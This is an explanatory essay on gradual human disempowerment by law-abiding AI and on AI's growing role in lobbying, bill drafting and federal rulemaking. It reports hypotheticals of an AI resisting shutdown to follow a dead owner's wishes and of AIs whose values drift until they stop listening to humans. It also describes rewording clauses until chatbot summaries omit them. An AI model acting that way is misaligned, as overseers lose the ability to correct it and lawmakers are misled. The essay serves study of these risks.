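# How law-abiding AI could reduce human influence over lawmaking, culture and public debate

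## What would it mean to lose influence without a law being broken?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of the idea. Earlier work on the dangers of AI mostly dealt with people who misuse AI, for example to carry out a cyberattack or make a bioweapon, and with AI systems that deceive their developers and then seize power. Both involve obvious wrongdoing, but gradual disempowerment need not. Drafting a bill, commenting on a regulation, filing a lawsuit, releasing a song and arguing with a voter are ordinarily legal, and they stay legal when AI does most of the work.

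Much of that software consists of AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, usually for a person or organisation (the agent's principal). A law-abiding AI is one that commits no illegal act, whatever its goals or its principal's goals. This definition does not require the AI to be honest or to serve anyone.

### Buying the farmland

A commenter on a post in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* raised a hypothetical case in which AIs legally buy agricultural land and put it to other uses until large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves. To add some detail, suppose a company run largely by AI agents wants flat land for data centres and solar panels. It offers a farmer twice what the field is worth as farmland. The farmer accepts, the company registers the deed and pays its taxes, and the neighbours sell too. Over some years, the region grows less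 food and food prices rise. Normally, higher prices would draw land back into farming, because people will pay a lot to eat. But in this scenario AI has also taken over most paid work, so many households have little income and cannot outbid the company. The shortage happens even though every seller was willing, every contract was valid and nobody wanted it.

Those households have lost influence. Human influence is the degree to which outcomes would change if people wanted something different, so people can lose it even if their welfare doesn't suffer. Suppose the company imports food and pays every resident a generous allowance, so nobody goes hungry. If the residents came to prefer orchards to server halls but wouldn't get them, they would have very little influence even though they live well.

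Consumers can lose influence over a market without anyone silencing them. Kulveit and colleagues cite a figure of about 70% for household spending's share of US GDP. At that share, if households move a tenth of their spending from one kind of good to another, about 7% of all demand moves too, and producers follow. If the household share fell to 5% (a number invented for this example), the same shift would move only 0.5% of demand. Producers would then have much less reason to respond, even if people wanted the goods just as much as before.

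### Whose wishes do the agents carry out?

Whether the land purchases reduce human influence depends on who directs the buying. If every household had a competent AI agent to bid for land, read planning notices and file objections, the agents would do the work, but the results would still follow what households want, perhaps more closely than they do now. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates of roughly this kind among their possible remedies.

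AI can also be a tool of a few people. The agents in the farmland story may serve the company's owners, who would get orchards if they wanted them. Humans would still have influence, but it would have passed from most people to a few, which is called power concentration.

AI may also pursue ends that no person chose. Matthew Barnett, who works at the automation start-up Mechanize, describes how this could happen in the discussion under his essay *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. Developers may aim for one set of goals and end up with a slightly different one. Or they may give the AI exactly the goals they intended, but circumstances then change. In Barnett's example, an AI faithfully serves a billionaire and, after the billionaire dies, continues to follow what it takes to be his or her wishes, possibly resisting shutdown on the same grounds. Kulveit and colleagues are most concerned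 with another route, which doesn't require any AI to have unintended goals. Each system follows its own instructions, but the combined result is something that none of the people giving instructions asked for.

One commenter asked Barnett where autonomous AIs would get their money, since humans start with all the wealth. AIs could work for wages, but the commenter doubted that those wages would exceed the cost of running the AIs unless law or strong social norms kept them higher. If that is right, the gains go to the AIs' owners, and the more immediate worry is that power becomes concentrated among those owners. Barnett's examples suggest that the owners' power may not stay separate from the AIs' power for long, since an AI can outlast its owner.

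### AIs as ordinary economic agents

Barnett's colleagues Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize after working on AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI. The company aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in this debate. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu hold what might be called the normal-economic-agents view, that AIs will work, trade and follow rules inside existing institutions and so would gain little from a takeover. Erdil explained the core of this view in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize.

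The argument starts with AIs joining the existing economy rather than building a separate one. Besiroglu thinks it is far more efficient for them to use existing supply chains and markets than to set up alone on some island. They begin as a small part of the workforce and grow over time into nearly all of it. As they grow, they work within norms and rules that exist to let parties coordinate, and undermining those rules has downsides. By the time AIs are strong enough to overturn the rules, they depend on them more than anyone else does.

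AIs would also gain little by seizing what humans own. Suppose AIs receive 95% of all income and humans 5% (again, invented figures). Seizing everything would raise the AIs' income by about a twentieth, but only if the seizure did no damage. If it shrank the economy by more than 5%, the AIs would end up poorer. The larger their share, the less they could gain. Erdil compares this to the position of the United States, which could probably invade Guatemala but doesn't, because it would gain too little.

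Erdil and Barnett think differing values do not change this much. In a podcast conversation at Epoch AI, they complain that people who fear an AI takeover ignore what social scientists have found about the causes of war. Parties with different aims are common and mostly do not fight. Wars tend to start when the two sides disagree about who would win, cannot trust each other to keep a deal, or refuse to bargain over something, such as a holy site or a piece of national territory. Otherwise, both sides do better by settling. Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AIs would be on one side and humans on the other. Societies almost never have wars between men and women, and Erdil asked Patel why the young don't band together against everyone else. Different AIs, working for different firms with different interests, may have no more reason to unite.

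Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, strengthens the property part of the argument. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could win the resulting war. Fellow feeling is part of what stops them, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere, and nobody could be sure of not being next. The same fear would restrain a group of AIs that thought of robbing humans, even after human labour had become worthless and people lived purely on what they owned, because the security of property does not depend on the owner being useful. The argument does not require AIs to have pleasant goals either, since an AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job, invest its pay and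 buy paperclips.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar case in the law paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harms, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and the prospect of further trades would make peace the better strategy for both. They add that these rights would not rule out every catastrophic conflict. Guive Assadi points out that their model, unlike his, assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour.

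Patel's best objection was that the East India Company could have gone on trading in India but took over instead. Erdil granted that AIs might do the same but thought there were many arguments against it. Probably the biggest, for him, concerns what AIs seem to want, as he finds it hard to imagine today's systems doing such a thing. Assadi argues that rational expropriation has mostly happened when two societies with no common legal system met abruptly, as in nineteenth-century Tasmania. Relations between humans and AIs that grew up in mixed organisations would be more like those between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach, who respect each other's property even though Amazon is vastly better organised. This depends on AIs developing gradually. A single AI that quickly surpassed everyone would have no one to coordinate with and no reason to protect property, and Assadi puts the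 chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%. The argument would also fail for AIs that could coordinate almost perfectly with one another, though Assadi thinks they would still face hidden information and broken promises.

Barnett replied to the farmland case that it would be bad if AIs left a large fraction of humanity destitute, and equally bad if humans did it. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks automation will create so much wealth that feeding everyone becomes easy. People would live on dividends, asset sales, welfare, charity, help from relatives, and jobs such as childcare where customers prefer a human. The commenter who had raised the case was unconvinced. Such jobs seemed far too few for the number of people who depend on work, and the commenter doubted that people without bargaining power would receive the other kinds of income.

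### The rules that AIs would be following

So far the argument has been about whether AIs would keep a fixed set of rules, but the rules could also change. In a conversation with Patel, Erdil predicted that countries would differ in how freely they let firms deploy AI, that the freer ones would do better, and that others would eventually copy them, much as most of the world took up the culture of the Industrial Revolution. Besiroglu added that the winning countries might be less liberal. The world might start to imitate norms like those of the United Arab Emirates, which he described as focused on creating a good environment for AI deployment. These might not be classical liberal norms, but AI would function well and produce a lot of value under them.

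Erdil immediately said this was an illustration, not a strong prediction. But Besiroglu returned to the idea later in the interview, arguing that if one country grew explosively with AI, others would have reasons both to embargo it and to adopt its style of government. Erdil and Barnett believe more generally that economic pressure shapes culture, values and institutions, and that places that refuse to adapt survive as pockets of little importance, as subsistence farming does.

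On this account, AIs could obey the law at every stage while competition between countries selects for laws that suit the deployment of AI. People's wishes would shape the law only where they happen to help deployment, or where a country is willing to give up growth to satisfy them. The normal-economic-agents view gives reasons to expect AIs to respect the rules, but not to expect the rules to keep reflecting what people want, and its own supporters seem fairly unconcerned about that.

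### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues begin from the institutions. Their argument has six claims, which in condensed form run as follows.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate human acts, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
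3. If AI reduces that reliance, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can cause drift in the rest. Money buys policy, for instance, and policy makes more money.
6. If enough of them drift together, humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive.

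The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Explicit control works through deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or criticising a book. Implicit control arises because institutions need human work and cooperation. A government needs taxpayers who produce something, clerks who turn up and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A company needs staff it can recruit and customers with wages to spend. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much it can harm them before it dies out. Nobody votes for this implicit control, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

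Explicit control partly depends on implicit control. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. If AI replaces them, the right to strike can remain fully intact in law while the employer stops caring whether anyone uses it.

People could lose influence because firms and governments adopt AI that helps them, without any AI plotting to bring this about. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, outlines how this might happen. A financial firm brings in AI traders and beats its rivals. Politicians win elections with AI advisers. These early adopters feel more powerful, and their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price falls because the AI's strategy really was better. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind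 public services well enough to change them. The AIs do as they were told throughout, but they were told to increase some measure of success, and that measure gradually diverges from what it was meant to track.

Kulveit and colleagues compare AI profits to oil money. Political scientists call a country a rentier state when its government lives largely on outside income, typically from oil, and only a little on taxing its citizens. Such a government has less need of a productive population, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. The oil money also lets the government keep the loyalty of those it does need, such as the army and the leading families. Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI profits to have the same effect. This is most a problem for the remedy that most people think of first, which is to tax AI firms and pay everyone an income if AI takes people's wages.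 The payments would replace the lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue.

The comparison with oil states may understate the change, because an oil state still needs people to staff its police and ministries, and a state that used AI for those jobs would not. One commenter on Kulveit's post thought labour was the wrong thing to look at, since rulers needed the labour of the masses for most of history and treated them badly anyway. In the commenter's view, firearms improved the lot of the masses by making mass armies worthwhile. Kulveit replied that one form of power can partly be converted into another, as when a government with oil income hires mercenaries. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize founders, shares their view that technology does much to determine politics, but treats this as a reason to doubt that citizens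 would fare well under governments that can do without their work.

Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less influence. The economy booms, share ownership or state payments keep incomes up, and a growing part of all activity has nothing to do with what people want. As a cultural example, Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who are marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. This happens in the farmland case, where AIs outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable in a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues think that either kind would be an enormous loss and that the process could end in extinction. 80,000 Hours is much less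 sure, and notes that some versions might look like a utopia managed by benevolent AI.

### Would anyone need to seize power?

The two camps agree on much of the forecast. Erdil told Patel that AIs will eventually drive most of the economy, and Besiroglu accepted that they might gradually come to determine what happens in the world. But Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett consider whether AIs would seize power, and conclude that it wouldn't be worth it for them, while Kulveit and colleagues consider whether institutions would remain accountable to people if nobody seized power.

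Erdil argues that once AIs earn nearly all income, humans are safe because they have so little left worth stealing. The other argument is that firms and governments would then have almost no reason to care what humans want. Both can be true of the same economy. Secure property rights protect what people own, but not how much say their ownership gives them over decisions. If humans owned everything at first, and their holdings then doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would be twice as rich but own only 2% of the economy.

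Patel suggested to his guests that a takeover could be the peaceful end of a negotiation in which people see that they are outmatched and accept small concessions. Besiroglu answered that a peaceful takeover would be much less worrying. The disagreement here is about values. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett defines peaceful human disempowerment as a decline in humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making without major violence or destruction. He would not call it peaceful if AIs stole all human wealth or subverted the legal and political process until people had no rights. He likens humanity's prospects to those of the landed aristocracy in the Industrial Revolution, which lost its dominance while many of its members grew richer. He thinks such an outcome would probably be morally good, or at least neutral. Erdil would be surprised if biological humans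 were still making all the important decisions in a million years, with or without AI.

Kulveit also objects that the Mechanize founders write as though the outcome were fixed and leave out the possibility that humanity gets better at making decisions together. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) attacks the same fatalism and argues that societies can favour some technologies over others.

In a 2023 comment, Barnett described a future in which humans retire and hand power to AIs while keeping their official titles. The AIs are happy to serve at first, but their values drift over the years and at some point they stop listening to humans. He called this very bad and was unsure what anyone could do about it. Kulveit later cited the comment to show how far Barnett's views had moved. Barnett replied that the scenario remains his best guess at how things could go wrong, but that his moral objection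 is mainly to sudden, unlawful or violent seizures of power. Yet in his scenario people hand over power lawfully, and have already given up the means to object when the AIs stop listening.

Evidence that AIs do not conspire would support Erdil's argument but barely affect Kulveit's. An institution that kept doing what people wanted after it no longer needed their work, taxes or consent would be evidence against Kulveit. Courts, voters or shareholders might force an institution to do this, but neither argument establishes whether they could.

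## How can AI shape legislation through lawful lobbying and drafting?

Lobbying means trying to persuade lawmakers and officials to write rules a certain way. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as one of the main ways money buys policy. In a campaign, someone usually follows the bills, finds the clause that matters to the client, drafts a change, chooses which lawmakers to approach, gives each a reason to agree, and keeps asking until the vote. AI can now do much of the reading and writing, but it can't host a fundraiser, and few lawmakers would trust it the way they trust a former colleague.

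### Following the bills

A trade association with members in every state may have to watch hundreds of bills, most of which don't affect it. In 2023 John Nay, a legal-technology researcher at Stanford, tested whether a language model could pick out relevant bills for his paper *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*. He gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the title and summary of a bill in Congress and a description of a listed company's business. The model had to judge whether the bill was relevant to the company and explain why. If it answered yes, it also drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

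The model's judgements of whether a bill was relevant to a company matched Nay's own labels about 75% of the time. A program that always answered "no" would have scored about 71%, because most bills are irrelevant to most companies. The previous OpenAI model scored only about 52%, so one new release took the technology from useless to slightly useful. Nay scored only the judgements of relevance, so we don't know whether the letters would have persuaded anyone.

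Companies now sell AI tools for monitoring legislation. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes PolicyNote, a FiscalNote product that sends alerts about new bills, forecasts their chances of passing and helps with drafting. Lobbyists and state lawmakers also use AI to transcribe hearings posted on YouTube, so one person can keep up with many committees.

Some lobbyists were wary of AI at first. In 2023, Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy told Ackley, in *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, that a person still had to read the legislation because they didn't really trust the AI yet. That reason weakens as models improve. Monitoring legislation with AI requires no access to lawmakers and little money beyond a subscription, though someone still has to decide what the client wants.

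### A clause that few people would notice

Once a lobbyist knows which bill matters, they need to find the words worth changing. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier expect AI to be especially useful for microlegislation, meaning small changes to legal text that serve a narrow interest and are hard to notice. Suppose a bill gives a tax credit to factories that open after 31 December 2027, and an amendment changes the year to 2026. Few people would notice the changed digit, but a firm whose factory opens in June 2027 might gain $40 million.

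Sanders and Schneier's example, in Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, is a 2013 Massachusetts bill that would have restricted the commercial use of data collected from schoolchildren online. Education advocates who cared about privacy liked it, but the bill came from Microsoft's lobbyists, who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. Because this was a whole bill, it is a better example of a hidden beneficiary than of a small change. Such cases are hard to judge. The advocates wanted privacy, and the bill might have given it to them, but they didn't know they were also helping Microsoft compete with Google.

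An AI system for microlegislation would need three parts, according to Sanders and Schneier.

1. A language model, trained further on past bills and their amendments, proposes huge numbers of small changes. It also predicts whether a human reader would see that a change matters.
2. An economic model estimates what each change would be worth to the client. Its estimates can then serve as the score that the language model learns to raise.
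3. A strategy model treats legislators, lobbyists and agencies as a network, and estimates how a donation, a news story or an ally's endorsement would spread through it and alter votes.

In their essay, Sanders and Schneier called the full system hypothetical. They thought the second part was the hardest, because someone has to turn the wording of an amendment into numbers that an economic model can use. The first part has since become easier in a way they did not discuss. Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of the Vermont House, told McQue that she regularly uses language models to summarise legislation. If many lawmakers read bills this way, a lobbyist could run a draft clause through the same popular chatbots and keep rewording it until the summaries left it out, without breaking any obvious law.

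Sanders and Schneier's evidence that microlegislation works comes from Amy McKay, the political scientist who coined the term. McKay studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Senators had turned some lobbyists' comments directly into amendments. Amendments were also more likely to pass when the groups behind them had given money to particular senators on the committee. This correlation suggests that outcomes are regular enough for a computer to predict, which the strategy model would depend on, but it may not mean that the money helped amendments pass, since groups may give to senators who already agree with them.

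Small clauses are easy to hide in large bills. According to Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, the defence authorisation bill for 2025 was 1,008 pages long when it left committee. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338 of them, and the version it passed ran to 1,484 pages. No member could have read all of that closely. AI could help watchdog groups as well as lobbyists, since both can easily ask a chatbot who gains from each amendment. But the watchdog has the harder job, because it has to check every clause without knowing which one the lobbyist wants to hide.

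### AI drafts reach the House's lawyers

In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT, which he called the first piece of federal legislation written by AI. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and aides and describes how, by August 2026, staff were using chatbots for speeches, hearing questions and amendments. That summer, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of a defence amendment with a chatbot's time-stamp still in it. Luna replied, correctly, that this was not illegal. House guidance allows AI to help write a bill but not to finalise one, and nobody the reporters asked knew of anyone being disciplined for breaking the rules.

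Most House bills pass through the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose non-partisan lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory language. In August 2026 Politico reported that AI was putting these lawyers under strain, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who had dealt with them. Someone who had advised the office on technology said that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write them from scratch (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). Four staff members involved in drafting said that AI use was becoming routine in the House. These are personal accounts, some anonymous, and none includes a count of AI-written drafts.

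Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, said AI would miss the difference between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026). A $1,000 credit cuts a person's tax bill by up to $1,000, but a $1,000 deduction saves someone who pays tax at 22% only $220. A lawyer reading the draft could not tell from the text whether a chatbot had picked the wrong word by accident or a lobbyist had picked it on purpose.

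The office already had a heavy workload. Warren Burke, the current Legislative Counsel, testified in March 2026 that it had prepared 30,494 bills during the 118th Congress, which ran from January 2023 to January 2025. That was almost three for every bill members introduced. The office had 68 attorneys in the second year of that Congress, which works out to about 450 bills and more than 300 amendments per attorney over the two years. At the time of the testimony it had 78 attorneys, 58% of whom had less than ten years of service.

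These numbers don't show that AI caused the workload. House members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–22 Congress, and almost all of that 49% rise came before ChatGPT existed. The number rose only another 9% in the next Congress, the first with chatbots. In the first sixty days of 2025, requests to the office were up 72% from the same period two years earlier. Chatbots may have contributed, but one party had also just taken control of the White House and both chambers. According to the March 2026 testimony, requests grew just 5.7% over thirteen months.

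The growth has other causes too. BPC Action's *BPCA FY27 Leg Branch House Appropriations Requests* points to *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress now has to spell out more of what it means. TaxProf Blog describes a longer decline in how carefully Congress drafts. Tax committees used to settle the policy before a few expert lawyers wrote the text. In the mid-1990s, the House tax committee began to require finished legal language before members debated a proposal, and over time more proposals came from outside groups. Chatbots make it easy to produce text before anyone has worked out the policy, but Congress had started doing this without them.

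Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* provides the best evidence on what AI has changed so far. He ran the Congressional Record and every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses through Pangram, an AI-text detector. AI had written about a quarter of the documents submitted to the Record in the most recent three months. Most of these were in the "extensions of remarks", where members put congratulations and commentary. Only about 3% of floor speeches were largely AI-written. He then had Claude rate the ideology of the texts. In both parties, AI-written speeches and remarks were more socially progressive than others, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. The difference in bills was smaller and seemed to come from symbolic resolutions rather than substantive legislation. Members who used AI did not introduce more bills, after he accounted for their earlier productivity.

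Decker thinks the progressive tilt reflects the house style of the AI companies' products, plus members' choices about which texts to give to AI. The result is still relevant to a worry that Priestley raised with McQue. Lawmakers are drafting with tools made by companies they regulate, and a company could tune its model to favour its own interests. Priestley has tested whether models would play down the harms of AI when asked, and to her surprise they gave her evidence of the risks. Decker's results suggest that a model's habits can reach official texts without anyone intending it, though so far mainly non-binding ones. His study would miss a single altered clause, and a commenter from the POPVOX Foundation, which tracks AI use in Congress, objected that bill counts don't measure legislative quality or oversight.

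For now, errors limit how much influence an AI-drafted bill can have. A sloppy clause is likely to attract the attention of the House's lawyers, and when they rebuild a draft, the wording that reaches the floor is largely theirs. This protection depends on AI continuing to make errors and the lawyers having time to look for them. By April 2025 Burke had also introduced a "formatting only" track at the office to save time for clients who want a full review. People who bring their own text can have it formatted without a lawyer checking what it does. Priestley said policy staff in Vermont fear that lobbyists' AI-written text could similarly go straight to a committee chair and skip the lawyers. She knew of no case where this had happened.

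### Choosing lawmakers and persuading them

Lobbyists choose whom to approach partly from public information, such as committee seats, past votes, donors and speeches, and AI can search all of this cheaply. Decker paid about $30 to have Claude rate the ideology of bills and speeches from two Congresses. Lobbyists also use private knowledge, such as who owes whom a favour and who stopped returning calls, and AI can organise this for someone who already has it. The Washington Post reported that one Republican aide gave Claude years of his contacts and text messages and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, including which exchanges had gone badly. A lobbyist could do the same with legislative staff, but a newcomer would have no past messages to load.

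AI can also write to each lawmaker individually. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators. Students had written some of the emails, and GPT-3, a model released that year, had written the rest. The emails covered six issues, including guns, abortion and schools, and argued from both the left and the right. The results were published in 2023 in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*. Legislators' offices replied less often to the AI-written emails, by under two percentage points.

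So a model that is primitive by current standards could already pass as a constituent. But a reply is only a small sign of influence. Kreps and Kriner did not measure whether any legislator changed a vote, and an office may answer every letter and then ignore it. Since 2020, congressional staff have also started using AI to sort constituent mail, so one AI may write a letter that another reads. If letters take no effort to write, staff have good reason to give them less attention, including those that worried people wrote themselves. Agencies that take public comments on their rules face the same problem.

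Following up still depends mostly on people. Hoefer told Ackley that he would take three or four meetings in person over ten online. Rich Gold, who runs lobbying at the law firm Holland & Knight, didn't think anything could replace walking into a room and reading the people in it within half a minute. Lobbyists have an interest in believing this, and they were talking about the AI of 2023, but their reasons have little to do with how well AI writes. A lawmaker who takes a lobbyist's word on a complicated bill is relying on someone who will want to come back next year and would suffer for having lied. Sanders and Schneier also concluded that AI could not supply access or money, and they expected the best-paid lobbyists, many of them former members of Congress, to keep their jobs.

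### What 535 memos would cost

Suppose a group wants to send each of the 535 voting members of Congress a memo that explains how a bill would affect the member's state or district and responds to the member's past statements. A staff member who costs $100 an hour needs three hours to write each memo. An AI system can draft one for 50 cents, and a staff member then spends ten minutes checking it. The group then wants a half-hour meeting with every office, for which it pays a senior lobbyist $500 an hour. These prices are all invented.

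| | Written by staff | Written by AI, checked by staff |
|---|---|---|
| 535 memos | $160,500 | $9,184 |
| 535 meetings | $133,750 | $133,750 |
| Total | $294,250 | $142,934 |

The memos now cost about one-seventeenth as much, and nearly all of that pays for checking. Without the checks, the group would pay only about $268, but it would risk sending a senator a made-up statistic about their own state. The cost of the whole campaign falls by only about half, because the meetings cost the same as before. Even this estimate assumes that every office agrees to a meeting, and many would not.

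### The AI industry's own money

AI companies can pay people to lobby for them, so they don't need AI to do it. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues at least once in 2025. This was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Lobbying firms took in almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This total excludes spending on in-house lobbyists and includes some fees for other issues, because firms don't have to itemise their fees by issue.

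AI developers' own lobbying spending started small but is growing fast. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone, when both it and OpenAI set new records, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Tanglis and O'Grady claim that this lobbying has stifled federal regulation of AI. Congress had passed no major AI law by early 2026, but a count of lobbyists can't show why, because many of them wanted different things. The record industry's trade association, for example, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and was trying to protect copyright from AI companies.

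The industry also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two main networks opposed each other. Leading the Future, whose funders included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wanted light regulation and a national rulebook that would override state laws. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

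Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's main AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, so the side that spent less got the result it wanted. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

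After that the networks pulled back. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest amount went to South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

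The cryptocurrency industry, which pioneered this kind of campaign, did badly too. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Crypto's main super PAC, Fairshake, still advertised a success rate of about 92%, which it achieved by backing many candidates who were going to win anyway. It won only ten of eighteen competitive races, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*.

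The AI networks may have more influence than these defeats suggest. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Most of the Republicans whom the networks backed in close races lost, but many Republicans would have lost without AI money. Super PACs can also have influence when their candidates lose. White argues that much of their power comes from lawmakers' fear of being the next target, and this fear may persuade a lawmaker to drop a bill that no voter had heard of. Still, the midterms are evidence of human influence in the sense used here, because voters wanted something different from what the networks wanted, and in many places they got it. Voters had strong views about data centres, which are large, visible and blamed for electricity bills, but they are much less able to punish lawmakers for a changed date on page 900 of a defence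 bill.

### Would small groups gain as much as large ones?

Some people, including some lobbyists, hope that cheaper lobbying will let tenants' unions and patients' groups do what only corporations could afford before. Paul Miller, who runs a small lobbying firm, told Ackley that AI could help firms like his analyse legislation faster and so compete with larger ones. Small groups are currently far behind corporations. Tanglis and O’Grady counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client on AI issues in 2025, since some lobbyists work for several clients. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and everyone else accounted for the other 18%.

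To test the claim with the invented prices above, suppose a small group has $10,000 and a large one has $300,000. Before AI, the small group could afford 33 memos and no meetings, while the large group could send a memo to all 535 offices and meet with each one. With AI, the small group can send a memo to every office and pay for three meetings. The large group can repeat its old campaign for less than half its budget and spend the rest on 628 more meetings, for a total of more than two per office.

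If memos move lawmakers, AI has closed the gap between the two groups. If meetings matter more, AI has widened it, since the large group's lead has grown from 535 meetings against none to 1,163 against three. The second case looks more likely. Lobbyists say they value meetings more, and McKay's results suggest that donations help too. Memos will also have less influence once every group can send 535 of them, because congressional offices will have no more time to read them. Sanders and Schneier similarly conclude that AI will mostly amplify the advantages of those who are already rich and influential.

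Small groups could gain more from AI that reads legislation than from AI that writes. Suppose a clause earns one company $10 million and costs ten million customers $2 each. The customers lose twice as much as the company gains, but none of them would pay a lawyer to find the clause. Looking for it might be worthwhile if a personal AI agent could find it for a few cents. The customers would still have to act together, and few people will write to Congress over $2, but an agent could write for them. The AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues propose might make a real difference here, provided that lawmakers listen to them.

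AI may have larger effects in state legislatures, where it could either increase outside influence or reduce legislators' dependence on it. Sanders and Schneier point out that winning a state seat can cost tens of thousands of dollars rather than millions, so a single donor who used AI to coordinate campaigns in many states could have a lot of influence. Many state legislators also have no paid staff, which makes them more dependent on whoever offers them a finished draft. AI gives them an alternative. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, uses it for policy research and for writing legislation. When Priestley wanted to protect data held by the state of Vermont, a chatbot pointed her to a privacy law in California. She asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, whether it had been involved in that law, and later introduced a bill based on it. She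 didn't need a lobbyist to bring her the idea, though it helped that she already wanted such a law.

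## What happens to regulation when AI writes both the comments and the rules?

Legislatures leave many details to agencies. A statute may tell an agency to reduce smog, and the agency then works out how much pollution a new furnace may emit. Voters don't choose the officials who write these rules, but they can comment on the drafts. In the United States, federal agencies follow a procedure called notice and comment, in which they publish a proposed rule, take public comments and must answer the significant ones. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic steps. AI can now do some of the work at most of them.

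1. The agency decides to write, change or repeal a rule. AI can search the existing rules for candidates, especially for repeal.
2. Staff draft the rule and a preamble that gives the reasons for it. AI can draft both.
3. The agency publishes the proposal, often after a White House office has reviewed it.
4. Anyone may send comments, typically for one or two months. AI can write them.
5. Staff read and sort the comments. AI can group them, summarise them and label each one as for or against.
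6. The agency publishes a final rule with its replies to the significant comments. AI can draft the replies.
7. Opponents can ask a court to strike the rule down, for instance because the agency ignored an important comment.

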